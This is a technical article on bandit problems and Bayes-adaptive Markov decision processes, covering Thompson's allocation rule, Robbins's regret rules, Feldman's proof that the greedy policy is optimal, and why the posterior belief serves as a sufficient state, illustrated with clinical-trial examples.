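# Bayes-Adaptive Markov Decision Processes and the Bayes-Optimal Solution of Bandit Problems

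## Bandit problems, Bayesian updating and Markov decision processes

In a bandit problem, a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown at the start, and can learn about an option only by trying it. In the usual example, a doctor has two treatments for one disease, and nobody knows how often either works. Patients arrive one at a time. The doctor must give each patient one of the two treatments, sees whether it worked before the next patient arrives, and wants as many patients as possible to recover.

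*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) states the problem in this form, with $T$ patients, a fixed success probability for each treatment, and a response that is either a success or a failure. Jacko traces the first statement of the problem to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician William R. Thompson, and its name to 1956. A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, so a gambler choosing between two machines with unknown payouts faces a "two-armed bandit". The options are still called "arms", and choosing one is called "pulling" it.

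Besides a medical treatment, an arm can be a headline that a news site could show or a price that a shop could offer, as in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). In the basic model, each arm's reward comes from a probability distribution that stays the same from round to round, and the chooser sees only the chosen arm's reward. For example, a doctor who gives treatment 1 never finds out what treatment 2 would have done for the same patient, whereas an investor who buys one stock can still see how all the others did.

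### Earning now and learning for later

The doctor's choice both treats the current patient and produces evidence for treating later patients. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, calls these earning and learning, and points out that one treatment may be best for earning while the other is best for learning.

Suppose the old treatment is known to cure 60% of patients. The new one has no record, and every success rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, so its expected success rate is 50%. The old treatment is the better choice if only one patient needs treatment, but it may not be if a thousand more are waiting. There is a 40% chance that the new treatment is better than the old one, and in that case its success rate averages 80%. A doctor who learned the new rate exactly could therefore expect to cure 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 80% = 68% of later patients, instead of 60%. Trying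 the new treatment on the first patient lowers that patient's expected chance of a cure from 60% to 50%, but gives the doctor a small part of that knowledge. The value of information of a single observation is the number of future cures it is expected to add. Computing it is most of the difficulty of bandit problems, because it depends on how the doctor will use all the later observations.

Clinical trials show the same conflict. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated trials run by bandit rules and compared them with other designs, including randomisation with fixed probabilities. The bandit rules put more patients on the better treatment but had much less statistical power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. This is to be expected because a rule that moves patients away from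 the losing arm leaves few patients there for comparison.

Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no actual trial had yet applied the bandit model. Berry reports that methods motivated by bandit problems have shaped scores of trials this century, and describes fifteen of them. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a trial can use methods motivated by bandit problems without running the mathematically optimal rule.

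### From prior to posterior

To weigh earning against learning, the doctor needs a way to express what is known about a success rate $p$ and how that knowledge changes with evidence. A Bayesian puts a probability distribution on $p$. The distribution before any data is the prior, and the distribution after the data is the posterior, or the belief.

For successes and failures the convenient choice is the Beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its density, in the form used in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), is

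$$f(p; a, b) = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}\; p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}.$$

The gamma-function fraction in front only makes the density integrate to 1. When $a = b = 1$, both exponents are 0, so Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, under which every success rate is equally likely.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed outcome. A success has probability $p$, so it raises the exponent of $p$ by one, and a failure has probability $1-p$, so it raises the exponent of $1-p$ by one. Beta($a$, $b$) therefore becomes Beta($a+1$, $b$) after a success and Beta($a$, $b+1$) after a failure. Given the prior, the posterior depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order. In a two-treatment trial, the four counts of successes and failures on each arm contain all the information in the data about the two success rates.

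The mean of Beta($a$, $b$) is $a/(a+b)$. This is also the probability that the next patient on that treatment recovers, averaged over the doctor's belief about $p$. This averaged forecast is called the predictive distribution. Starting from Beta(1,1), the forecast is 1/2. A success changes the belief to Beta(2,1) and the forecast to 2/3. A failure after that changes the belief to Beta(2,2) and the forecast back to 1/2.

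Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,2) both have mean 1/2, but Beta(2,2) is more concentrated around it, so another success would raise its mean only to 3/5, compared with 2/3 for Beta(1,1). At Beta(50,50) the mean is still 1/2, but the standard deviation is about 0.05, down from about 0.29 at Beta(1,1), and one more patient's outcome would barely change the belief. Two treatments can therefore look equally good for the next patient but differ greatly in how much we would learn from that patient's outcome.

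The prior has to come from somewhere. Jacko mentions historical data and expert opinion, and Berry counts the need to choose a prior as the price of the Bayesian approach. The treatments also need not be separate matters, as they are when each has its own Beta distribution. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study two coins about which only two hypotheses are open, "coin 1 is better" and "coin 2 is better". In their symmetric case the better coin wins with probability $\theta$ and the worse one with probability $1-\theta$. Take $\theta = 0.7$ and even odds at the start. One win on coin 1 raises the probability that coin 1 is better to

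$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.7,$$

and it lowers the forecast for coin 2 from 0.5 to 0.42, although nobody has tossed coin 2.

### Markov decision processes

Bayes' rule tells the doctor what to believe after each patient. It does not say which treatment to give, and for that one needs a theory of decisions whose effects reach into the future. The standard model is the Markov decision process. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for learning from reward, gives the usual ingredients:

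- a set of states $s$, one of which holds at any moment, in full view of the decision-maker;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- rewards $R(s, a)$, the expected immediate payoff of that action in that state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$, where a reward that arrives $t$ rounds later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

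The best attainable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, assuming optimal actions from then on. The equation replaces a search through every long-range plan with a one-step comparison of actions at each state.

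In a simple example, a farmer has one field, which is either fertile or exhausted. Each season the farmer plants it or lets it rest.

| State | Action | Reward | Next season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile | Plant | 10 | fertile or exhausted, 1/2 each |
| Fertile | Rest | 0 | fertile |
| Exhausted | Plant | 4 | exhausted |
| Exhausted | Rest | 0 | fertile |

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy is to plant the field when it is fertile and rest it when it is exhausted. Its values satisfy $V_F = 10 + 0.9\,(\tfrac12 V_F + \tfrac12 V_E)$ and $V_E = 0.9\,V_F$, which gives $V_F \approx 69.0$ and $V_E \approx 62.1$. Planting the exhausted field for one season and then returning to the policy is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 62.1 \approx 59.9$, which is less than 62.1. Resting the fertile field for one season is worth $0.9 \times 69.0 \approx 62.1$, which is less than 69.0. Neither change helps, so the Bellman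 equation holds and the policy is optimal. If the farmer planted every season, because planting an exhausted field yields 4 and resting it yields 0, an exhausted field would be worth only 40.

Resting the field earns the farmer nothing that season, but it is worthwhile because it leads to a better state, and the equation includes the value of that state. A doctor who tries an unproven treatment on an early patient makes the same sort of sacrifice, though the improvement is in the doctor's knowledge.

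### Horizon and discounting

How much to give up now depends on how much future there is, and one can set this in two ways. A finite horizon counts the rewards of a fixed number of rounds, usually all at full weight. The value then depends on the number of rounds left, $n$, as well as on the state:

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0(s) = 0.$$

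One solves it backwards from the last season. In that season the farmer plants regardless of the field's condition, earning 10 if it is rested and 4 if it is exhausted. With two seasons left and an exhausted field, planting twice brings 4 + 4 = 8, while resting and then planting brings 0 + 10 = 10. The farmer therefore does better to rest an exhausted field when two seasons are left, but to plant it when only one is left. Similarly, the last patient in a bandit problem gets the treatment with the higher mean, since nobody will use anything learned from the result.

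Under geometric discounting, there is no last round, and each round of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. The future looks the same from every round, so an optimal policy can ignore the round number. Murphy interprets the discount factor as meaning that the process has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. Hirling and colleagues give a corresponding rule of thumb, an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Villar and colleagues stop their calculations at patient 750, whose recovery has less than a thousandth of the weight of the first patient's.

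In the field example, a discount factor below 1/2 makes it optimal to plant exhausted soil. Hirling and colleagues found that the discount factor has a corresponding effect on learning. In one of their two-coin problems, one coin is more informative, and for some beliefs it is optimal to toss that coin even though the other has a higher expected payoff. The range of such beliefs widens as $\gamma$ rises, because there are more future tosses in which to use the information.

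The choice between discounting and a finite horizon for a medical trial depends partly on whom the trial is meant to serve. Discounting gives later patients less weight than earlier ones, which is hard to defend if every cure counts the same. A finite horizon avoids this, but it requires specifying the number of patients. Berry prefers to use the "patient horizon", which includes people who will fall ill after the trial ends, and Berry allows that their number may be uncertain.

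### Averages over a prior and guarantees for every parameter

A separate choice concerns what "expected" reward means when the success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ are unknown. For any fixed pair of rates, a policy has some expected number of successes. The Bayesian objective averages that number over the prior. With independent uniform priors, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{successes} \mid p_1, p_2\big]\; dp_1\, dp_2 .$$

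The other approach, the frequentist one, treats $p_1$ and $p_2$ as fixed and evaluates a policy separately at each pair $(p_1, p_2)$. No policy is best at every pair, because giving everyone treatment 1 is optimal when $p_1 > p_2$ and giving everyone treatment 2 is optimal when $p_2 > p_1$. Berry calls the search for such a policy a dead end, since a doctor who knew which treatment was better would have no problem to solve.

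Averaging over the prior gives each policy a single score, so policies can be compared. "Always treatment 1" is optimal for some pairs of success rates and terrible for others, but under uniform priors its average success rate is 0.5, the same as any other policy that ignores the results. A doctor who knew both rates from the start would average 0.667, the mean of the larger of two uniform numbers. Berry calculated in 1973 that the optimal policy for 100 patients averages 0.649, which is most of the way from 0.5 to 0.667.

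A policy can perform well on average over the prior and still do badly at some pairs of true rates, and those pairs may be the ones that matter if the prior is far from the truth. In 1952 the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked that, whatever the true rates, the average regret per patient (the shortfall against always using the better treatment) should shrink to zero as the number of patients grows. Villar and colleagues note that a policy can meet this requirement only if it returns to every arm infinitely often, however poor an arm looks. Maximizing the Bayesian average carries no such condition, and a guarantee about the infinite future may be of little use to early patients.

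Jacko sorts the literature into three schools. Berry's school uses finite horizons, and the school of the statistician John Gittins uses discounted rewards. In both, the horizon or discount factor determines how much learning is worth. Robbins's school prioritizes identifying the better arm over the rewards collected along the way.

### What could the state be?

The Bellman equation seems suited to the Bayesian objective because it weighs present sacrifices against future gains. Using it requires specifying the states, and the bandit problem appears to have none. Unlike the farmer's field, which changes with use, the treatments have the same success rates for the last patient as for the first, whatever the doctor has done in between. *Multi-Armed Bandits* (Rao, 2020), a set of lecture slides, notes that the environment has no notion of state because pulling an arm only draws a sample from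 that arm's distribution.

One can take this at face value. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) describes a bandit as a degenerate Markov decision process with a single state, to which every action leads back. If $\mu_a$ is the mean reward of arm $a$, the Bellman equation shrinks to

$$V = \max_a \big[\mu_a + \gamma V\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\max_a \mu_a}{1-\gamma}.$$

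The correct solution is to pull the best arm every time, but the doctor can't apply it without knowing the means. A worse problem is that a policy assigns actions to states, so with only one state it prescribes the same action in every round. A doctor who followed such a policy would treat the next patient the same way after ten failures in a row as after ten successes, and would never learn from the results. A sensible doctor's choices change from patient to patient, so they must depend on a state that also changes. The success rates are fixed, so the state must include something else.

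## Thompson's allocation rule and the first dynamic programs, 1933 to 1962

The earliest proposal for the bandit problem, in Thompson's 1933 paper, made each choice depend on the doctor's evidence, which changes from patient to patient. Thompson had no theory of sequential decisions to draw on. In a passage that Jacko quotes, he argued that nobody could object to "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when the action could not wait for more. He thought this mattered most where data came in slowly or where the individuals treated were valuable.

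### Allocation by probability

Thompson's rule gives treatment 1 to a share of patients equal to the posterior probability that it has the higher success rate. If that probability is 90%, then 90% of patients get treatment 1 and 10% get treatment 2, and the shares change as results come in.

Suppose treatment 1 has cured both of its first two patients and treatment 2 has failed with its only one. With uniform priors, the beliefs are Beta(3,1) and Beta(1,2). The first has density $3p^2$, and under the second the probability of a rate below $p$ is $1-(1-p)^2$. Therefore

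$$\Pr(p_1 > p_2 \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 3p^2\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]\,dp = 0.9 .$$

The modern form of the rule, Thompson sampling, avoids the integral. For each patient, the doctor (or more likely a computer) does the following:

1. Draw one success rate at random from each treatment's posterior.
2. Give the patient the treatment with the higher drawn rate.
3. Update that treatment's posterior with the outcome.

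The two forms agree because the drawn rates have the same joint distribution as the doctor's belief about the true rates. If the doctor assigns 90% probability to $p_1 > p_2$, the rate drawn for treatment 1 is higher 90% of the time. The same steps work for any number of arms, a case Thompson took up in 1935.

Thompson did not derive the rule from an objective such as maximising the expected number of cures, and it does not generally achieve that maximum. If the next patient in the example is the last, only the forecasts matter, and they are 3/4 for treatment 1 and 1/3 for treatment 2. Thompson's rule still gives treatment 2 with probability 10%, which lowers the expected number of cures by 0.1 × (3/4 − 1/3), or about 0.04. The probability would also be 10% with a thousand patients still to come, when experimenting is worth far more. Much later, researchers studied how close the rule comes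 to the optimum.

Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*, credit Thompson with the first idea of the greedy policy, which they call "myopic". Thompson's rule only loosely resembles the greedy policy, which would give treatment 1 to every patient in the example until its mean fell below that of treatment 2. Randomness is also useful in medicine because, under a deterministic rule, staff who know the results so far can work out the next patient's treatment, and this can bias how they treat and assess that patient. Jacko lists Thompson's rule as the start of one of the main approaches to randomising patients adaptively.

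### Robbins and the problem without a prior

Researchers knew of the bandit problem during the Second World War but made little progress on it. According to Jacko, the statistician Peter Whittle later recalled a suggestion that the Allies drop the problem over Germany "as the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem again, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. A gambler has two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for each head. Robbins assumed no prior and judged a rule by its average regret, or loss per toss, for every possible pair of biases.

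Robbins's first rule was to stay with a coin after a head and switch after a tail. Suppose the coins land heads with probability 0.75 and 0.25, and the gambler wins $1 for each head. The gambler leaves a coin only after a tail, so an average run lasts 4 tosses on the better coin and 4/3 on the worse. Three quarters of the tosses therefore go to the better coin, and the gambler wins an average of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 cents per toss, 12.5 cents less than by always tossing the better coin. Robbins showed that this long-run loss is never more than 17.2 cents per toss, which happens when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads 58.6% of the time. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose an average of 50 cents per toss.

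This rule uses only the last toss, so the gambler keeps returning to the worse coin however much evidence there is against it. Robbins wanted the average loss to shrink to zero for every pair of coins, so he devised a second rule. The gambler fixes in advance an infinite but increasingly sparse list of tosses for each coin, and on all other tosses uses the coin with the better average so far. The lists could be tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on for coin A, and tosses 2, 20, 200 and so on for coin B. Both averages converge to the true probabilities, so the gambler eventually uses the better coin on every toss outside the lists. The listed tosses become so rare, with only 13 in the first million, that their contribution to the average loss shrinks to zero.

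The lists also keep the gambler trying both coins forever. Any rule that meets Robbins's condition must do this, because a gambler who abandons a coin may have seen only an unlucky run. The condition is still easy to satisfy. Lists a thousand times sparser would also meet it, though they could leave the gambler on the wrong coin for much longer. Robbins saw that a stricter standard was possible for a fixed number of tosses, which was to find the rule whose worst loss over all pairs of coins is smallest, but he left that problem open. He also credited the statistician Abraham Wald with outlining a general inductive method for designing experiments step by step, but noted that nobody yet had explicit recipes for problems of practical interest.

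### Dynamic programming in 1956

Two 1956 papers applied backward induction to bandits. They put a prior on the treatments' success rates and worked back from later patients to earlier ones. One paper was by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, and the other was by Richard Bellman, who had developed the Bellman equation.

Both papers considered a standard treatment with a known success rate and a new one with an unknown rate. Bradt and his co-authors counted the successes among a fixed number of patients, while Bellman used geometric discounting over an infinite horizon. Jacko's survey at one point uses Bellman's term "two-machine problem" for the version with two unknown rates, but its fuller account of Bellman's model has one rate known, which is consistent with later work on bandits.

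When the standard treatment's success rate is known and the new one's is not, the optimal policy has two stages, either of which may be empty. *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials* (Berry, 1976) describes them as an information-gathering stage on the new treatment, followed by the standard treatment for everyone else. The doctor never goes back to the new treatment. Using the standard one leaves the doctor's belief unchanged and no more patients to treat than before, so the case for experimenting gets no stronger. If there is any chance that the new treatment is better, then with enough patients ahead it can be optimal to continue it through an arbitrarily long series of failures.

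Finding when to stop remained difficult because it takes a backward calculation for each prior and horizon. With two unknown rates, the policy also no longer has just two stages, because the doctor may switch back and forth any number of times. According to Jacko, Gluss extended Bellman's approach to two unknown arms in 1962, and in 1964 Steck programmed it on a Univac 1105 computer and listed the optimal choices for a problem cut off at 25 patients.

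Bradt, Johnson and Karlin made more progress on a different prior, in which the doctor knows the two success rates, say 75% and 25%, but not which treatment has which. By Jacko's account, they proved that the greedy policy is optimal when the two rates sum to 1, whatever the prior probability that treatment 1 is better. This holds even if the doctor knows only that the rates sum to 1.

This is because both treatments then give the doctor the same information. A success on treatment 1 has probability $p_1$, and so does a failure on treatment 2, because $1-p_2 = p_1$. These two outcomes therefore change the doctor's belief in the same way. The same holds for a failure on treatment 1 and a success on treatment 2. The choice of treatment therefore depends only on the patient's own chance of a cure.

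For a known pair of rates with any other sum, they proved that the greedy policy eventually identifies the better treatment and conjectured that it is optimal. According to Chen and colleagues, they checked the conjecture for fewer than eight patients. The general case remained open until 1962.

### Why the greedy policy is optimal in Feldman's problem

In 1962 Feldman proved the conjecture for any number of patients. Call the two known rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\alpha > \beta$, and let $\xi$ be the current probability that treatment 1 is the one with rate $\alpha$. Treatment 1's expected success rate exceeds treatment 2's by

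$$[\xi\alpha + (1-\xi)\beta] - [\xi\beta + (1-\xi)\alpha] = (\alpha-\beta)(2\xi-1).$$

The greedy policy therefore gives treatment 1 whenever $\xi$ is above 1/2, and treatment 2 whenever it is below.

Equal information no longer explains why it is optimal to give the treatment that looks better. Suppose the rates are 50% and 0%, $\xi = 0.6$, and two patients are left. Giving treatment 1 now yields 0.30 expected cures for the first patient and, after the best use of the result, 0.35 for the second. Giving treatment 2 now yields 0.20 and 0.40. Treatment 2 looks worse but is more informative, so giving it first adds 0.05 expected cures for the second patient and loses 0.10 for the first. Feldman's theorem implies that for this kind of prior the gain from information never exceeds the immediate loss, however many patients remain.

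Chen and colleagues' proof compares two plans. The first is to give treatment 1 now and be greedy afterwards, and the second is to give treatment 2 now and be greedy afterwards. Let $\Delta_n(\xi)$ be the first plan's advantage in expected cures with $n$ patients left. A doctor who gives treatment 1, then treatment 2, and is greedy from the third patient on can expect the same total as one who reverses the first two treatments, because the order of the two results does not matter. Both plans can therefore be compared with this common total.

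"Treatment 1, then greedy" departs from the benchmark only if the greedy choice for the second patient is treatment 1 again, and "treatment 2, then greedy" only if it is treatment 2 again. Writing $\xi^{(1)}$ and $\xi^{(2)}$ for the updated probability after a patient on treatment 1 or 2, this gives

$$\Delta_n(\xi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{n-1}(\xi^{(1)});\ \xi^{(1)} \ge \tfrac12\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{n-1}(\xi^{(2)});\ \xi^{(2)} < \tfrac12\big],$$

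where each average counts only the outcomes that meet the condition after the semicolon. In the example, the first term is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10. Their sum is the 0.05 by which the first plan's total of 0.65 exceeds the second's 0.60.

If $\Delta_{n-1}$ is positive above 1/2 and negative below, the first term is a gain and the second a loss. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that as $\xi$ rises, the gain grows and the loss shrinks. At $\xi = 1/2$ they cancel, because the two treatments are then interchangeable. So $\Delta_n$ is also positive above 1/2 and negative below, and if the greedy policy is optimal for $n-1$ patients, it is optimal for $n$. They adapted the induction from Rodman's *On the Many-armed Bandit Problem* (1978), which had extended Feldman's result to more than two arms.

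Feldman's policy is easy to carry out. With $s_i$ successes and $f_i$ failures on treatment $i$, and prior probability $r$ that treatment 1 is the better one, the doctor gives treatment 1 when

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{s_1-s_2}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}\right)^{f_1-f_2} > 1 .$$

For rates of 75% and 25% and even prior odds, this means choosing the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures. Berry calculated that over 100 patients this policy cures an average of 74.0%, against 75% for a doctor who knows the better treatment from the start. It gives the better treatment to about 98 of the 100. A doctor using the policy doesn't need to know how many patients will come, because the policy is the same for every horizon.

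Chen and colleagues proved that, with two arms, the greedy policy also maximises the probability of reaching any given number of successes. A doctor with this prior who wants the best chance of at least 60 cures should therefore follow the same policy as one who wants the highest expected number of cures.

### Where the greedy policy fails

Under Feldman's prior, evidence that one treatment is good is also evidence that the other is bad. The result still holds if each treatment independently has rate $\alpha$ or $\beta$. When both have the same rate, every policy does equally well, so only the cases in which the rates differ affect the choice, and those cases are Feldman's original problem. Jacko credits this observation to Berry.

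More importantly, both treatments have the same two possible rates. A doctor who knew one treatment's rate would therefore know whether it was as good or as bad as a treatment could be. In either case, the doctor would have no reason to give a patient the treatment with the lower expected rate to learn about it.

The greedy policy can fail when one treatment is known to have a middling success rate. Suppose treatment 1 cures exactly half of patients. Treatment 2 cures everyone with probability 0.4, and otherwise cures nobody. Its expected success rate is 40%, so a greedy doctor gives treatment 1 to everyone, never learns about treatment 2, and expects 50 cures among 100 patients. A doctor who tries treatment 2 on the first patient learns whether it works, uses the better treatment on the rest, and expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 99 = 69.7 cures. Even with only two patients, trying treatment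 2 first raises the expected number of cures from 1 to 1.1.

This prior allows only two pairs of success rates, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kelley, 1974) studied priors on any two pairs $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, characterised the optimal policy, and found the exact conditions on the four numbers under which the greedy policy is optimal. With two hypotheses, the belief is still a single probability, and the optimal policy can be simple even when it is not greedy. *Further Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* (Keener, 1985) showed that with an infinite horizon, it is optimal to use one arm when that probability is above a threshold and the other arm when it is below. In Feldman's problem the threshold is 1/2.

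There is no such short description for priors that spread over many possible rates, such as independent uniform priors. In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, Berry (1972) proved a partial result, known as staying with a winner, for independent arms and a finite number of patients. If a treatment is optimal for one patient and succeeds, it is also optimal for the next. After a failure, the optimal policy switches treatments in some cases but not in others. The greedy policy also stays with a winner but may respond differently to a failure.

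This result requires independence. Suppose a doctor will treat two patients, and it is equally likely that treatments 1 and 2 cure 80% and 90% of patients, respectively, or that they cure 20% and 0%. The doctor should start with treatment 1. A success makes the first possibility more likely, so the doctor should then switch to treatment 2, which now has a 72% chance of curing the next patient, against 68% for treatment 1. A failure lowers the chances to 32% for treatment 1 and 18% for treatment 2, so the doctor should stay with treatment 1. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin had already given an example in which the only optimal policy switches after a success and stays after a failure.

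In 1976 Berry tried to keep the convenience of Feldman's policy by replacing a general prior with a two-point one. For independent uniform priors, the higher of the two rates averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so the doctor acts as if the treatments were known to have these rates, without knowing which is which. This policy is optimal for fewer than five patients, and Berry found it close to optimal, on average over the prior, in trials of up to 100. Jacko tested much the same rule at four fixed pairs of rates, in trials of 120 to 2,400 patients, and it generally did badly. The ordinary greedy policy did even worse, because it often settled on the inferior treatment. The two studies measured different things, but a policy that ignores the horizon can be expected to lose more as the horizon grows. Jacko knows of no way to find the exact optimum under priors such as independent uniform ones except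 numerical computation.

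## How the posterior becomes the state of a Markov decision process, 1956 to 2002

In a bandit problem, the doctor's belief about the fixed success rates changes with every patient. Taking that belief as the state turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, to which the Bellman equation applies. The 1956 papers did this for a single unknown treatment. The construction works for any number of arms and any prior, including independent uniform priors, for which the problem has no short solution.

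### The construction

Let $\theta_a$ be the unknown mean reward of arm $a$, which for a treatment is its success rate. Let $b$ be the doctor's belief, a probability distribution over the mean rewards of all the arms together. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, set out the four ingredients of the decision process:

- The state is the current belief $b$.
- The action is the arm to pull.
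- The reward is the posterior mean of that arm, $\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b]$.
- The next state is the belief $b'$ that results from drawing a reward from the arm's predictive distribution and applying Bayes' rule.

When each pull gives a success or a failure and the beliefs are Beta distributions, each pull adds 1 to one of the Beta parameters. Cserna, Petrik and colleagues (2017), in *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors*, write the state as the list of these parameters. In the earlier trial, treatment 1 had two successes and treatment 2 had one failure, so the beliefs are Beta(3,1) and Beta(1,2).

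| Treatment | Expected reward | Outcome | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | success | 3/4 | Beta(4,1), Beta(1,2) |
| 1 | 3/4 | failure | 1/4 | Beta(3,2), Beta(1,2) |
| 2 | 1/3 | success | 1/3 | Beta(3,1), Beta(2,2) |
| 2 | 1/3 | failure | 2/3 | Beta(3,1), Beta(1,3) |

The doctor can calculate every number in the table from the belief before treating anyone, which makes the problem solvable. The Bellman equation for the single-state version of the bandit contained the unknown success rates, so the doctor could not use it.

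The reward in the table is an expected success, although a real patient either recovers or does not. Jacko proves that, for any policy, the expected total is the same if the doctor is instead credited only at the end of the trial, with the number of successes observed.

In this example the two arms are independent, so a pull changes only the belief about the arm pulled. Van Hee (1978), a monograph on controlling Markov chains with partly unknown transition probabilities, includes a proof that initially independent beliefs remain independent. With a prior like Feldman's, one result changes the forecasts for both treatments, so the state has to be the joint belief. In Feldman's problem, that belief is the single probability $\xi$ that treatment 1 is the better one.

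With $n$ rounds left and all rewards at full weight, the Bellman equation is

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b] + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(b') \mid b, a\big] \Big\}, \qquad V_0(b) = 0.$$

Under geometric discounting the round number drops out:

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(b') \mid b, a\big] \Big\}.$$

A Bayes-optimal policy pulls an arm attaining the maximum in every state. The decision process is the bandit's Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. With a finite horizon, its state includes both the belief and the number of rounds left. Jacko points out that in a trial of fixed size, the counts of successes and failures already determine the number of rounds left.

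"Optimal" here is relative to the prior. As van Hee notes, the prior can also be read as weights for how much the decision-maker cares about doing well at each possible parameter value, which suits someone who dislikes treating a success rate as random. The mathematics is the same under both readings.

### Why the belief is enough

A policy that looks only at the belief ignores some of the data. With a uniform prior, one success and one failure on treatment 1 lead to Beta(2,2) whichever came first. Perhaps a doctor who also remembered the order could do better. To show that this is impossible, let $h$ be the full history of arms pulled and rewards received, and let $b(h)$ be the resulting posterior. Three facts are needed:

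1. The expected reward of arm $a$ after history $h$ is $\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b(h)]$.
2. The probability of each possible next reward depends on $h$ only through $b(h)$.
3. The next belief depends only on $b(h)$, the arm and the new reward.

The second fact holds because the rewards are independent given the success rates, so past patients' results affect the forecast only through what they reveal about those rates. The third holds because one can apply Bayes' rule to one observation at a time.

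The history also includes the doctor's own choices, but they are not evidence about the success rates. The probability of a history contains a factor for each choice. Because the doctor chooses based only on past results, that factor is the same whatever the true rates are, so it cancels from Bayes' rule. It would not cancel if a colleague with private knowledge of the rates had picked the treatments, because the choices would then reveal some of that knowledge.

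Now take any policy $\pi$, including one that uses the whole history, and let $W_n^\pi(h)$ be its expected reward over the last $n$ rounds, starting from history $h$. The claim is that $W_n^\pi(h) \le V_n(b(h))$. With no rounds left, both sides are 0. If the claim holds for $n-1$ rounds and $\pi$ pulls arm $a$ after $h$, then

$$W_n^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b(h)] + \mathbb{E}\big[W_{n-1}^\pi(h') \mid h, a\big] \le \mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b(h)] + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(b') \mid b(h), a\big] \le V_n(b(h)),$$

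where $h'$ is the history after the next reward. The first inequality uses the claim for $n-1$ rounds together with the second and third facts, and the last holds because $V_n$ takes the best arm. The policy that pulls the maximising arm attains equality throughout, so no use of the history can beat it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the argument extends to discounting, because everything after round $n$ contributes at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks to zero.

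In this sense, the belief is a sufficient statistic, or information state. It keeps everything in the history that is needed for optimal decisions. Van Hee proves a stronger result, using a method that Strauch published in 1966. For every policy that uses the history, optimal or not, there is a policy that uses only the belief and the round number and has the same expected reward in every round.

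At each belief, the replacement policy gives each treatment with the probability that the original policy would have given it, averaged over all the histories that lead to that belief. Suppose a doctor always gives treatment 1 to the first two patients. After one success and one failure, the doctor gives the third patient treatment 1 if the success came second, and treatment 2 if the failure did. The two orders are equally likely, so a doctor who ignores the order and chooses the third treatment by tossing a fair coin has the same expected number of cures and the same chances of reaching each later belief.

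Whether the belief $\xi$ is a sufficient state depends on the objective. In Feldman's problem, $\xi$ does not record how many patients have recovered. A doctor maximising expected cures does not need this count, because past cures add the same amount to the total whatever comes next. A doctor maximising the probability of at least 60 cures would generally need it, although the greedy policy is optimal for both objectives in Feldman's two-armed case.

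The belief must also take into account everything informative that the decision-maker sees, so Van Hee's model allows for observations beyond the rewards and states. For example, a manager can't tell from the length of a queue how many customers arrived, because some may have left. If the manager is unsure of the arrival rate, recording only the length loses evidence about it.

### A random belief about a fixed quantity

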